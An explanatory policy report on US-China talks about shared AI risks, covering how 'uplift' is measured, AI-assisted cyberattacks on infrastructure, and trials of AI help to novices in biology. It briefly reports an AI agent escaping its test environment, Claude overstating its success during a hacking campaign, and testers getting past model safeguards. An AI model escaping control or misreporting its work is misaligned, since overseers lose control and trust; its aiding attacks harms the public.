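# Can the United States and China agree on standards for AI risks they share? Non-state actors and frontier models

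## What is being negotiated, and what does "uplift" mean?

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they compete over chips, models and military advantage. They also share the risk that a criminal gang or terrorist group could use a model from either country to attack a power grid, a hospital or a whole population in either one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two governments had agreed to hold talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue. The talks could in time produce a shared standard, meaning a rule, threshold or test that both countries apply to their own developers.

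Each country has a reason to care about the other's rules. Kyle Chan, one of four essayists in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, warns of "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for the model with the fewest restrictions. If an American model refuses to help someone break into an American hospital's network, the refusal does little to protect the hospital when a Chinese model of similar ability will help. Likewise, a Chinese model's refusal does little to protect a Chinese hospital when a similar American model will help.

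### Models, actors and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so the set of frontier models changes as the technology improves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report by Chinese and international experts, also defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

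Lawmakers tend to want a numerical threshold. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes a rough consensus forming around compute. It suggests a band starting at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, for models whose abilities also go well beyond those of earlier models. A number is easier to check than a capability, but regulators would have to keep revising it because better algorithms get the same ability out of less computing.

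A non-state actor is a person or group not acting for a government, such as a criminal gang, a terrorist group or a lone attacker. State and non-state actors are not always easy to tell apart. Qi Haotian, another of the Brookings essayists, points out that models, data, talent and cloud services cross borders, and that companies and individual developers often operate between state regulation and private use.

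Safeguards are measures that make a model harder to misuse. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch accounts for suspicious behaviour, or remove dangerous material from the training data. Which of these work depends on how the developer releases the model. Users reach a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a partner, and the company can monitor them and cut them off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") and run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters or account monitoring. Trained refusals and the effects of removing dangerous training data remain in the downloaded model, though users can train it further.

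The difference matters for diplomacy because prominent Chinese developers release open-weight models. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) describes the shock in Silicon Valley when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American models.

### How to measure uplift

Uplift is how much more someone can do with an AI model than with other available tools, such as a search engine. The simplest measure is the success rate of people who have the model minus the success rate of similar people who have only the other tools. Chan uses "malicious uplift" for the case that worries governments, in which would-be attackers attempt a harmful task.

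The same subtraction can measure uplift on harmless tasks. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about someone falling ill at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each had a 2024 AI model to consult (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

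When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted those same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the group without the models had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. Access to the models therefore gave users no uplift. Part of the problem was that users left some of the necessary information out of their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations the team read closely. Users also failed to include correct suggestions from the models in their final answers.

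Today's models are much stronger, so a repeat of the study might come out differently. A comparison group is still needed because uplift is what a person gains from having the model, which a high score on a biology or hacking test does not measure. The gain could be small because the person cannot use the answers, or because a search engine would have supplied them anyway. Random assignment matters too, since people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more motivated. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other ways such a trial can go wrong, including control group members quietly using AI and the developer updating the model halfway through.

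Organisations also define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, count any increase in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has used "uplift studies" for work on how bad actors could carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and has applied it to the change in performance from one version of a model to the next. Two governments could therefore agree to restrict models that give "significant uplift" and mean different things by it. They would also have to agree on what to compare a new model with, since it may add a lot to what a search engine offers but very little to what a free, downloadable model already offers.

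### Misuse, malfunction and military use

Talks between the two governments could cover three kinds of AI risk. The first is misuse, in which a non-state actor uses a working model for a harmful purpose. The second is malfunction, in which a system does something that neither its developer nor its user intended. In the extreme case, people lose control of it. Xiao gives the example of an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. The third is military use, in which the states themselves deliberately use AI, for example in autonomous weapons or in the systems that command nuclear forces.

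Some experts divide the field differently. Xiao uses categories from the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts. These include misuse and malfunction, but have "systemic risks", such as effects on jobs, instead of military use. Qiao and colleagues leave military AI out of their report, though they call it an important part of the subject.

The categories can overlap in a crisis, when misuse or a malfunction could lead to a military confrontation. Chan describes an attacker who disguises a cyberattack to look as if it came from the other country. Xiao worries about a technical failure that one government mistakes for a hostile act.

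Many proposals begin with misuse by non-state actors, which Xiao calls the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. The main reason, according to Zheng Lefeng, also in the Brookings collection, is that the two governments would be limiting third parties and could leave each other's AI development alone. Neither would have to accept a weaker position against its rival. Both are also potential victims, so each gains when the other's models become harder to abuse. R. David Edelman, an American participant in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, similarly says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the talks rest on mutual interest, not mutual trust.

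Military questions are harder to separate from the rivalry. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, note that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for either side to be open about them soon, and that promises about them are hard to verify. They recommend building on principles the two countries already share before starting substantive military talks. Malfunctions fall somewhere in between. Both countries want reliable systems, but a serious discussion of failures requires comparing how each side tests its best models, and Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet.

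Misuse may be harder to agree on than this suggests. Xiao thinks systemic risks, such as harm to children, may be even less politically sensitive than misuse. Edelman doubts that the two presidents could discuss something as delicate as AI-assisted bioterrorism. Limiting third parties is also less separate from limiting each other than Zheng suggests, because criminals use the same models as everyone else. For example, a rule against releasing the weights of certain models would be aimed at terrorists, but it would restrict companies, especially those whose business depends on open release.

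### Treaties, statements, standards and parallel rules

An agreement on any of these risks could take several forms. One is a treaty, which binds states under international law and in the United States normally needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. The usual model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Zheng argues that decades of practice under that treaty, though it was aimed at states, also kept nuclear materials away from terrorists, because governments controlled the materials and took responsibility for firms and people in their territory. Zheng does not think this can be copied for AI, which is cheap, commercial and easy to replicate. A treaty also does not guarantee that anyone can check compliance. Michael O'Hanlon, the fourth Brookings essayist, notes that states have never agreed on a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention.

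A political statement records what leaders say they intend and has no legal force. In Lima in 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zheng calls this "largely symbolic" but also takes it as proof that the rivals can converge where a risk is unacceptable to both. The agreement of September 2026 is also a political statement, and each government published its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both. The White House announced an "SI Dialogue" that would meet next "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November 2026". Treaty negotiators would have had to settle even small differences like these before anyone signed.

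A technical standard specifies how to do or measure something, such as which tests a developer should run to check a model for dangerous biological knowledge, or what counts as an AI incident. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. With parallel national rules, each government regulates its own developers under its own law, and the two sets of rules are similar, whether by design or by coincidence. The GCSP commentary finds similar rules on reporting serious AI incidents in California, New York and China. It argues that aviation, nuclear power and public health adopted prompt reporting without waiting for international treaties. The drawback of parallel rules is that either government can change its own at any time without owing the other an explanation.

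These forms can be combined. Leaders might state an aim, experts might write a test for it, and each country might make the test compulsory at home. A treaty looks the least likely of the four for now, because in November 2026 President Trump rejected global AI regulation while President Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

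### Official talks and the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. In a Track II dialogue, experts and former officials meet without authority to negotiate for anyone, so nothing they agree on commits their governments. Edelman describes its purpose as exploring where policies might overlap, in a setting whose results governments can disown completely. Participants also have time to spend a hundred hours discussing one subject, which officials rarely do. Several such dialogues exist between China and the United States. One on the digital economy brings together former officials, academics and people from industry for off-the-record talks, and publishes joint recommendations such as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

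The Track II dialogue closest to shared AI risks began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Its hosts are the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for it, and the teams have met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Colin Kahl, a former US undersecretary of defense, spoke at a Brookings event (2025) as head of the American delegation. The Chinese team, as listed in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Report* on the dialogue (2024), included two retired senior colonels, scholars from several universities and institutes, and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

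Much of the early work concerned weapons, and a good deal of it involved defining terms. By February 2023 the Chinese side had proposed 64 terms for a glossary and the American side 42, and they had joint interpretations of 25. For the first six terms they discussed, including "autonomous weapons systems", they compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published rather than trying to write a common one. This work is slow, but the confusion over "uplift" suggests why it is necessary.

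The participants had also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings published that conclusion months before the two presidents said much the same in Lima. It is hard to know whether the experts influenced the presidents.

The dialogue has since turned to non-state actors, and that work led to the four Brookings essays, two by American members and two by Chinese members. The essays discuss whether and under what conditions the two countries could coordinate against misuse, and whether coordination between only the two would be enough. All four authors favour trying, but this is weak evidence of what their governments would accept, since people who think such talks are pointless are unlikely to join them. Their differences are more informative. Chan concentrates on what Washington and Beijing could do together. Qi wants cooperation to proceed in small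 steps and to leave room for poorer countries to develop their own AI. Zheng thinks a deal between the two powers is necessary but far from sufficient, and would use it to start a wider agreement through the United Nations. O'Hanlon supports Chan's ideas but doubts they can work while the major powers are preparing to use the same technologies against each other, and ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a way to coexist that both can accept.

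## How much does AI help criminals and other groups attack critical infrastructure?

By late 2026 AI had made many cyberattacks faster and cheaper, and people with little training could run attacks that used to take a skilled team. It is much less certain whether AI also lets criminals do things no criminal could do before, such as black out a city. The evidence comes from tests in which researchers have a model attack a simulated network, and from the agencies that deal with real attacks.

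### Skill, labour and time

An attacker usually has to find a weakness in the target's software, work out how to exploit it, and then move through the network to whatever is worth stealing or damaging. These steps used to require people with years of practice. An AI agent can now do much of the work while a person supervises.

In autumn 2026, the tool that worried police most was ARTEX, a free program that uses a language model to run an attack from first scan to stolen data. It is meant for penetration testing, in which companies attack their own systems to find weaknesses. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints an alert from the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once.

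Cheap labour also changes which targets are worth attacking. An attack is worthwhile when the chance of success times the value of the prize is greater than the cost of trying. If a break-in takes $20,000 of skilled work and succeeds one time in a hundred, the target must be worth more than $2 million. If an AI agent cuts the cost to $200 and the odds stay the same, that threshold falls to $20,000, and small clinics or rural water companies that attackers used to ignore become worth attacking.

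Those numbers are invented, but real costs are in the same range or lower. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent about $85 on a long simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A run of the same length cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models are less capable (open models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months in this test), but an attacker can afford many failed attempts at about a dollar each.

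Defenders also have less time. When a software company publishes a fix, or "patch", for a flaw, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw, then attack customers who have not installed it. If a model can write the attack in hours, those customers have less time to install the patch. Attackers also move faster inside the network. The FBI knows of ARTEX intrusions that went from choosing a target to administrator-level control in under three hours. If a hospital's only security specialist works days, an evening intrusion could go unnoticed until the next morning.

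### Why it is harder to stop a pump than to steal a file

Damaging a water-treatment plant takes more steps than stealing a bank's customer records, which a thief can do by reaching a computer that holds them and copying the files. The computers that run a plant's pumps and valves, called operational technology, often sit on a separate network from the office machines. Each plant has its own mix of equipment, some of it decades old, so what an attacker learns at one plant may be useless at the next. The attacker must also understand the physical process well enough to know which change would do harm, and then get past automatic shutoffs and staff who can run the equipment by hand.

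These obstacles protect power and water more than banks and hospitals, whose services depend heavily on ordinary computers. Criminals who lock a hospital's patient records and demand a ransom can delay operations without tampering with scanners or ventilators. A bank may have to stop making payments if it cannot trust its ledger.

Utilities can be vulnerable in the same way. In 2021, before any of the models discussed here existed, a ransomware gang broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution. An attacker may therefore not need to know how to control the machinery if a breach of the business computers leads the operator to shut it down.

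### Tests of the strongest models

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. This programme, Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

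Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two skills that the announcement had conflated, finding flaws and exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack).

AI's ability to develop exploits did jump. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

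The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, which is very heavily audited software, and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than older tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's main improvements were raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws were serious.

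Organisations that are slow to patch are especially exposed, because the evidence of a jump in AI capability is strongest for exploit development, the skill an attacker needs once a flaw is public.

AISI tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an agent must reach a given objective on its own.

| Simulation | What it imitates | Model | Runs that succeeded |
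|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32-step attack on a weakly defended company | Mythos Preview, first test | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | The same | Mythos Preview, later test | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 7-step attack on an industrial control system | Mythos Preview, first test | None |
| Cooling Tower | The same | Mythos Preview, later test | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Attack on a well-secured research company | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
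| Zero Energy | The same | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | The same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first Mythos results and estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the later results. Of the two test ranges, Cooling Tower is more relevant to power and water. In the first test there, Mythos got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so AISI learned little about how it would handle the machinery. The later successes are better evidence of what it can do, but a seven-step simulation is very different from a real power station, and nobody was defending either range.

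Zero Energy was supposed to be much harder, and AISI spent five months on it with help from a security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models found a way in, although AISI had not deliberately planted one. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built tools when existing ones failed, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last a lot longer.

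*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several qualifications to the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team watching for intruders. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today.

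AISI tested the models' capabilities but did not measure how much they would help a human attacker (uplift). In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, people who talked to a model failed to get most of its knowledge from it. That problem is less likely when the user only has to state a goal and pay the bill. A criminal would still need access to a model this capable without its safeguards, which may be the harder part.

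### Attacks in the field

In the best-known early case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. Claude sometimes overstated its success, for example by reporting login details that did not work. foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos* notes that the International AI Safety Report discussed AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical in 2025 but described real ones by state-level actors in 2026.

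The espionage campaign is poor evidence of what a gang could do, because the state-backed group behind it had staff and money. ARTEX is better evidence, and the FBI says attackers have used it since at least August 2026 against firms in finance, energy, healthcare, telecommunications and other industries. Attackers took the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another attack, on users of a cloud backup service, led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 other organisations.

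The developer took ARTEX down in October, but copies were already circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the takedown. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

On 24 November the NCSC warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who combine tools like ARTEX with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC found that, compared with people working without such tools, the agents search more thoroughly, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now.

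On 5 December, the FBI issued *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). The notice describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, in several critical infrastructure sectors. (An executive order tells US agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) The FBI named no victims or culprits. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to "numerous" automated attacks on governments and infrastructure organisations.

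These reports make a good case that attacks have become cheaper and faster. The NCSC and the FBI reached that view separately, and their view fits AISI's cost figures. The evidence that attacks have become more frequent is weaker. The FBI gave no count of incidents, and a rise in AI-assisted attacks could partly reflect the same criminals switching to AI tools. As recently as 3 November, British officials said that flaws were being found much faster but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

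The field reports describe almost no new kinds of attack. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and that a typical attacker could already get the tools the agents used. This is only partly reassuring, because agencies are more likely to catch noisy attacks than quiet ones, and many of these attackers were running cheap models much less capable than the ones that invented their own methods on Zero Energy.

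### Do defenders gain as much?

AI arguably helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders can use the same models, and they also have the source code, permission to test and, in Project Glasswing, a head start. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the patch, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw against them.

Epoch AI reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks said it got a year's worth of penetration testing from frontier models in under three weeks. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to search their own cloud systems for faulty settings, and found and fixed several real ones.

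These organisations all have skilled staff, though, and the argument is much weaker for organisations that patch slowly. Suppose a hospital takes 45 days to install a patch (these figures are also invented). If attackers need 30 days to turn the published flaw into a working attack, the hospital is exposed for 15 days. If they need one day, it is exposed for 44. A company that patches in three days goes from no exposure to two days. Every extra flaw that a defender's model finds leads to another patch, which exposes the hospital for another 44 days unless it can patch faster. The hospital may even be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

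The NCSC now wants organisations to put fewer systems on the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Many hospitals and utilities will struggle to do this. A hospital may have to wait for a manufacturer to approve an update to a medical device, and a power company may have to wait for planned maintenance before it can shut down equipment to patch it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place.

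NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that defenders have more to lose from a mistake. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a server can move on to the next target, but a defender's agent that wrongly cuts off a hospital's network causes the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on.

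Chismon's view looks right for hospitals, small utilities and local governments, but too gloomy for large software companies. Good basic security could still help the slower organisations, since it would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC has seen, but they have had that advice for years. Limits on the models themselves appeal to both governments partly because they could protect organisations that will not be patching within hours any time soon.

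### Documented and projected harms

The documented harms are mostly thefts and break-ins. The clearest case is the South Korean data on finance. The FBI lists energy and healthcare among the industries that ARTEX users have attacked, but the notable campaigns it describes did not involve blackouts or cancelled operations. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks behind the NCSC's warning caused downtime, while others gave attackers access they could use later. The FBI's December notice also defines "critical infrastructure" broadly enough to include government and law enforcement, so a break-in at a county office would count, as would one at a power station.

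Serious physical disruption remains a projection. In the Brookings essays, Kyle Chan gives the hypothetical example of a hard-to-stop attack on a utility or bank that destabilises a country's energy or financial system. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reported that more than 100 signatories of an open letter, including AI companies, warned of a "limited window" to prepare and named hospitals among the organisations that could soon be at risk. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Of the four sectors, hospitals and banks look likely to suffer serious disruption first, because an attacker can stop much of their work from an ordinary computer. For power and water, the most direct public evidence is still three successful runs on a simulated control system.

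## How much does AI help non-experts cause a biological or chemical attack?

People with no scientific training answer hard biology questions and write laboratory plans much better with AI than with an internet search. It is less clear how much AI helps them with the laboratory work itself. In the largest public trial, beginners with AI did no better overall than those without it, but the models dated from mid-2025 and the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit.

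Physical work matters more in a biological or chemical attack than in hacking, where an AI agent can carry out most of an attack by itself. Someone planning a biological or chemical attack has to obtain and handle materials, and may learn only days later that something went wrong.

### Why an attack is a chain of steps

An attacker has to decide what to make, plan the work, get materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, and then use the weapon to hurt people. A failure at any step ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

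Suppose an attack takes five steps and a beginner has a 0.3 chance of succeeding at each. The overall chance of success is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Now suppose a chatbot raises the chance to 0.9 at the two steps that depend most on knowledge. The overall chance becomes 0.9² × 0.3³, or 2.2%. That is nine times as high, but about 98 of every 100 attempts would still fail.

How worrying this is depends on how many people try. The expected number of successes rises from about 0.02 to 0.2 with ten attempts, and from about 2 to 22 with a thousand. AI could also lead more people to try by making an attack look feasible.

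Even if the chatbot made the two knowledge steps certain to succeed, the other three would limit the overall chance of success to 2.7%. This is one reason many proposals focus on materials, for example by screening DNA orders. Qi Haotian argues in the Brookings essays that AI design tools are most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak and materials cross borders easily.

The steps in a real attack are not independent, though, because someone good at one laboratory task is probably good at others. An attacker who is in no hurry can also retry a failed step. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, three attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps therefore probably understates the danger from patient or skilled people.

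### Chatbots and biological design tools

A biological design tool is a model trained on data such as genetic sequences or protein structures. Researchers use it to predict how molecules will behave or to propose new ones, usually to look for drugs or vaccines.

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes how specialists used to divide the risk between two kinds of AI tool. Chatbots "raise the floor" by giving beginners knowledge that only experts had before, while design tools "raise the ceiling" by helping experts make something more dangerous. In the five-step example, a chatbot would raise the chance that an attempt succeeds, and a design tool would mainly raise the harm a successful attempt causes.

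This division is becoming less useful because AI agents can now run design tools for people who could not use them alone. Developers are also adapting general models for specialists. OpenAI offers its life-sciences model to eligible organisations through a "trusted-access" programme, according to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

In the best-known chemical example, described in MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a design tool for drug discovery was repurposed and proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. These were only candidates on a computer, and someone would still have had to get the ingredients and make one. The trials described below all concern biology, so they provide little evidence of how much AI helps with practical chemistry.

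### What do the models know?

In 2025, researchers released the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, cautions that the test measures knowledge and not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

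AISI has its own biology and chemistry tests, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first outscored the biologists in 2024 and led them by up to 60% by late 2025, and their chemistry performance was catching up quickly. The models still struggled with a multi-stage genetic design task without help.

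Newer models can still be poor at deciding what to do next in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agents received the evidence the scientists had at the time, and their choices were compared with what the laboratory did. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents read earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. A beginner, unlike an expert, probably could not supply such hints.

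None of these tests involves a human user, so models that score high may still not help non-experts in a laboratory, just as high-scoring models did not help users in Bean and colleagues' medical study.

### Trials with beginners

Three studies compared beginners who could use AI with beginners who could use only other internet sources. Zhang and colleagues gave them computer tasks, and AISI had them write laboratory plans. The research organisation Active Site ran its trial in a real laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

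| Study | Participants and task | Models | Result, AI against internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners, eight sets of computer tasks | Mostly first half of 2025 | 4.16 times as accurate |
| AISI | Non-experts writing laboratory plans | Released by October 2025 | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible plan |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners, eight weeks in a laboratory | Mid-2025 | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% |

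The fourfold gain on computer tasks started from a low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, points out that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%. But the tasks were hard, and beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also attempted. The models alone often did better than beginners using them, so the beginners were not using the models to their full potential. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

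AISI's figure of 4.7 compares the two groups' odds of writing a feasible plan, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* misreads it by describing non-experts with AI as almost five times more likely to write one. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34% of the AI group did, which is 3.4 times the share. If half of the internet group had succeeded, it would mean 82% of the AI group did, which is less than twice the share.

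AISI also reported that beginners in its internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with help from AI. It said it hoped to publish more of those results, so for now they are hard to compare with Active Site's.

Active Site's trial came closest to real conditions. Participants had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked without instructions on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the models' safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) switched off. The other 76 used the internet with AI blocked. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group finished all three core tasks.

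So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They later calculated that the low completion rate left only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The results showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and 69% of it learned to grow cells, against 55% of the internet group. In an analysis added later, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced the chance of success.

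Even a small gain could matter if it applied to every step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of completing the whole sequence depends on the product of the chances of success at each task. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of five independent steps, the overall chance would rise more than fivefold.

### Does practical skill still protect people?

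The low completion rate is the best evidence that it does. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and the right materials, and paid participants by the hour, yet only about one in seventeen finished. A real attacker would also have to set up the laboratory, obtain the materials and combine the separate tasks, probably in secret. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because beginners learn more from watching someone work than from reading a description.

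Others think the trial mostly measured the faults of old models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' chats and notebooks for one task, in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before the hands-on work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 started the hands-on work with a choice and a method that could have succeeded. Of those, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count.

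Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the mid-2025 models gave wrong advice on several important points that 2026 models get right. The newer models handled badly written questions better.

The 41% figure is probably too high for beginners in general, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Good advice also doesn't guarantee a successful experiment. But the reanalysis weakens the claim that poor hands-on skill was the main obstacle in that task.

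A second objection concerns "tacit knowledge", the specialist term for know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) complain that the term covers abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can pick up manual techniques in weeks without a teacher, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills.

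Active Site's results partly support them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, which the researchers had expected to be much harder. But very few people completed the whole sequence, and the LabBench scores suggest that even recent models cannot reliably supply an expert's judgement. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether an attacker would need that judgement. This is hard to debate in public because specialists have good reason not to share the details that would settle it.

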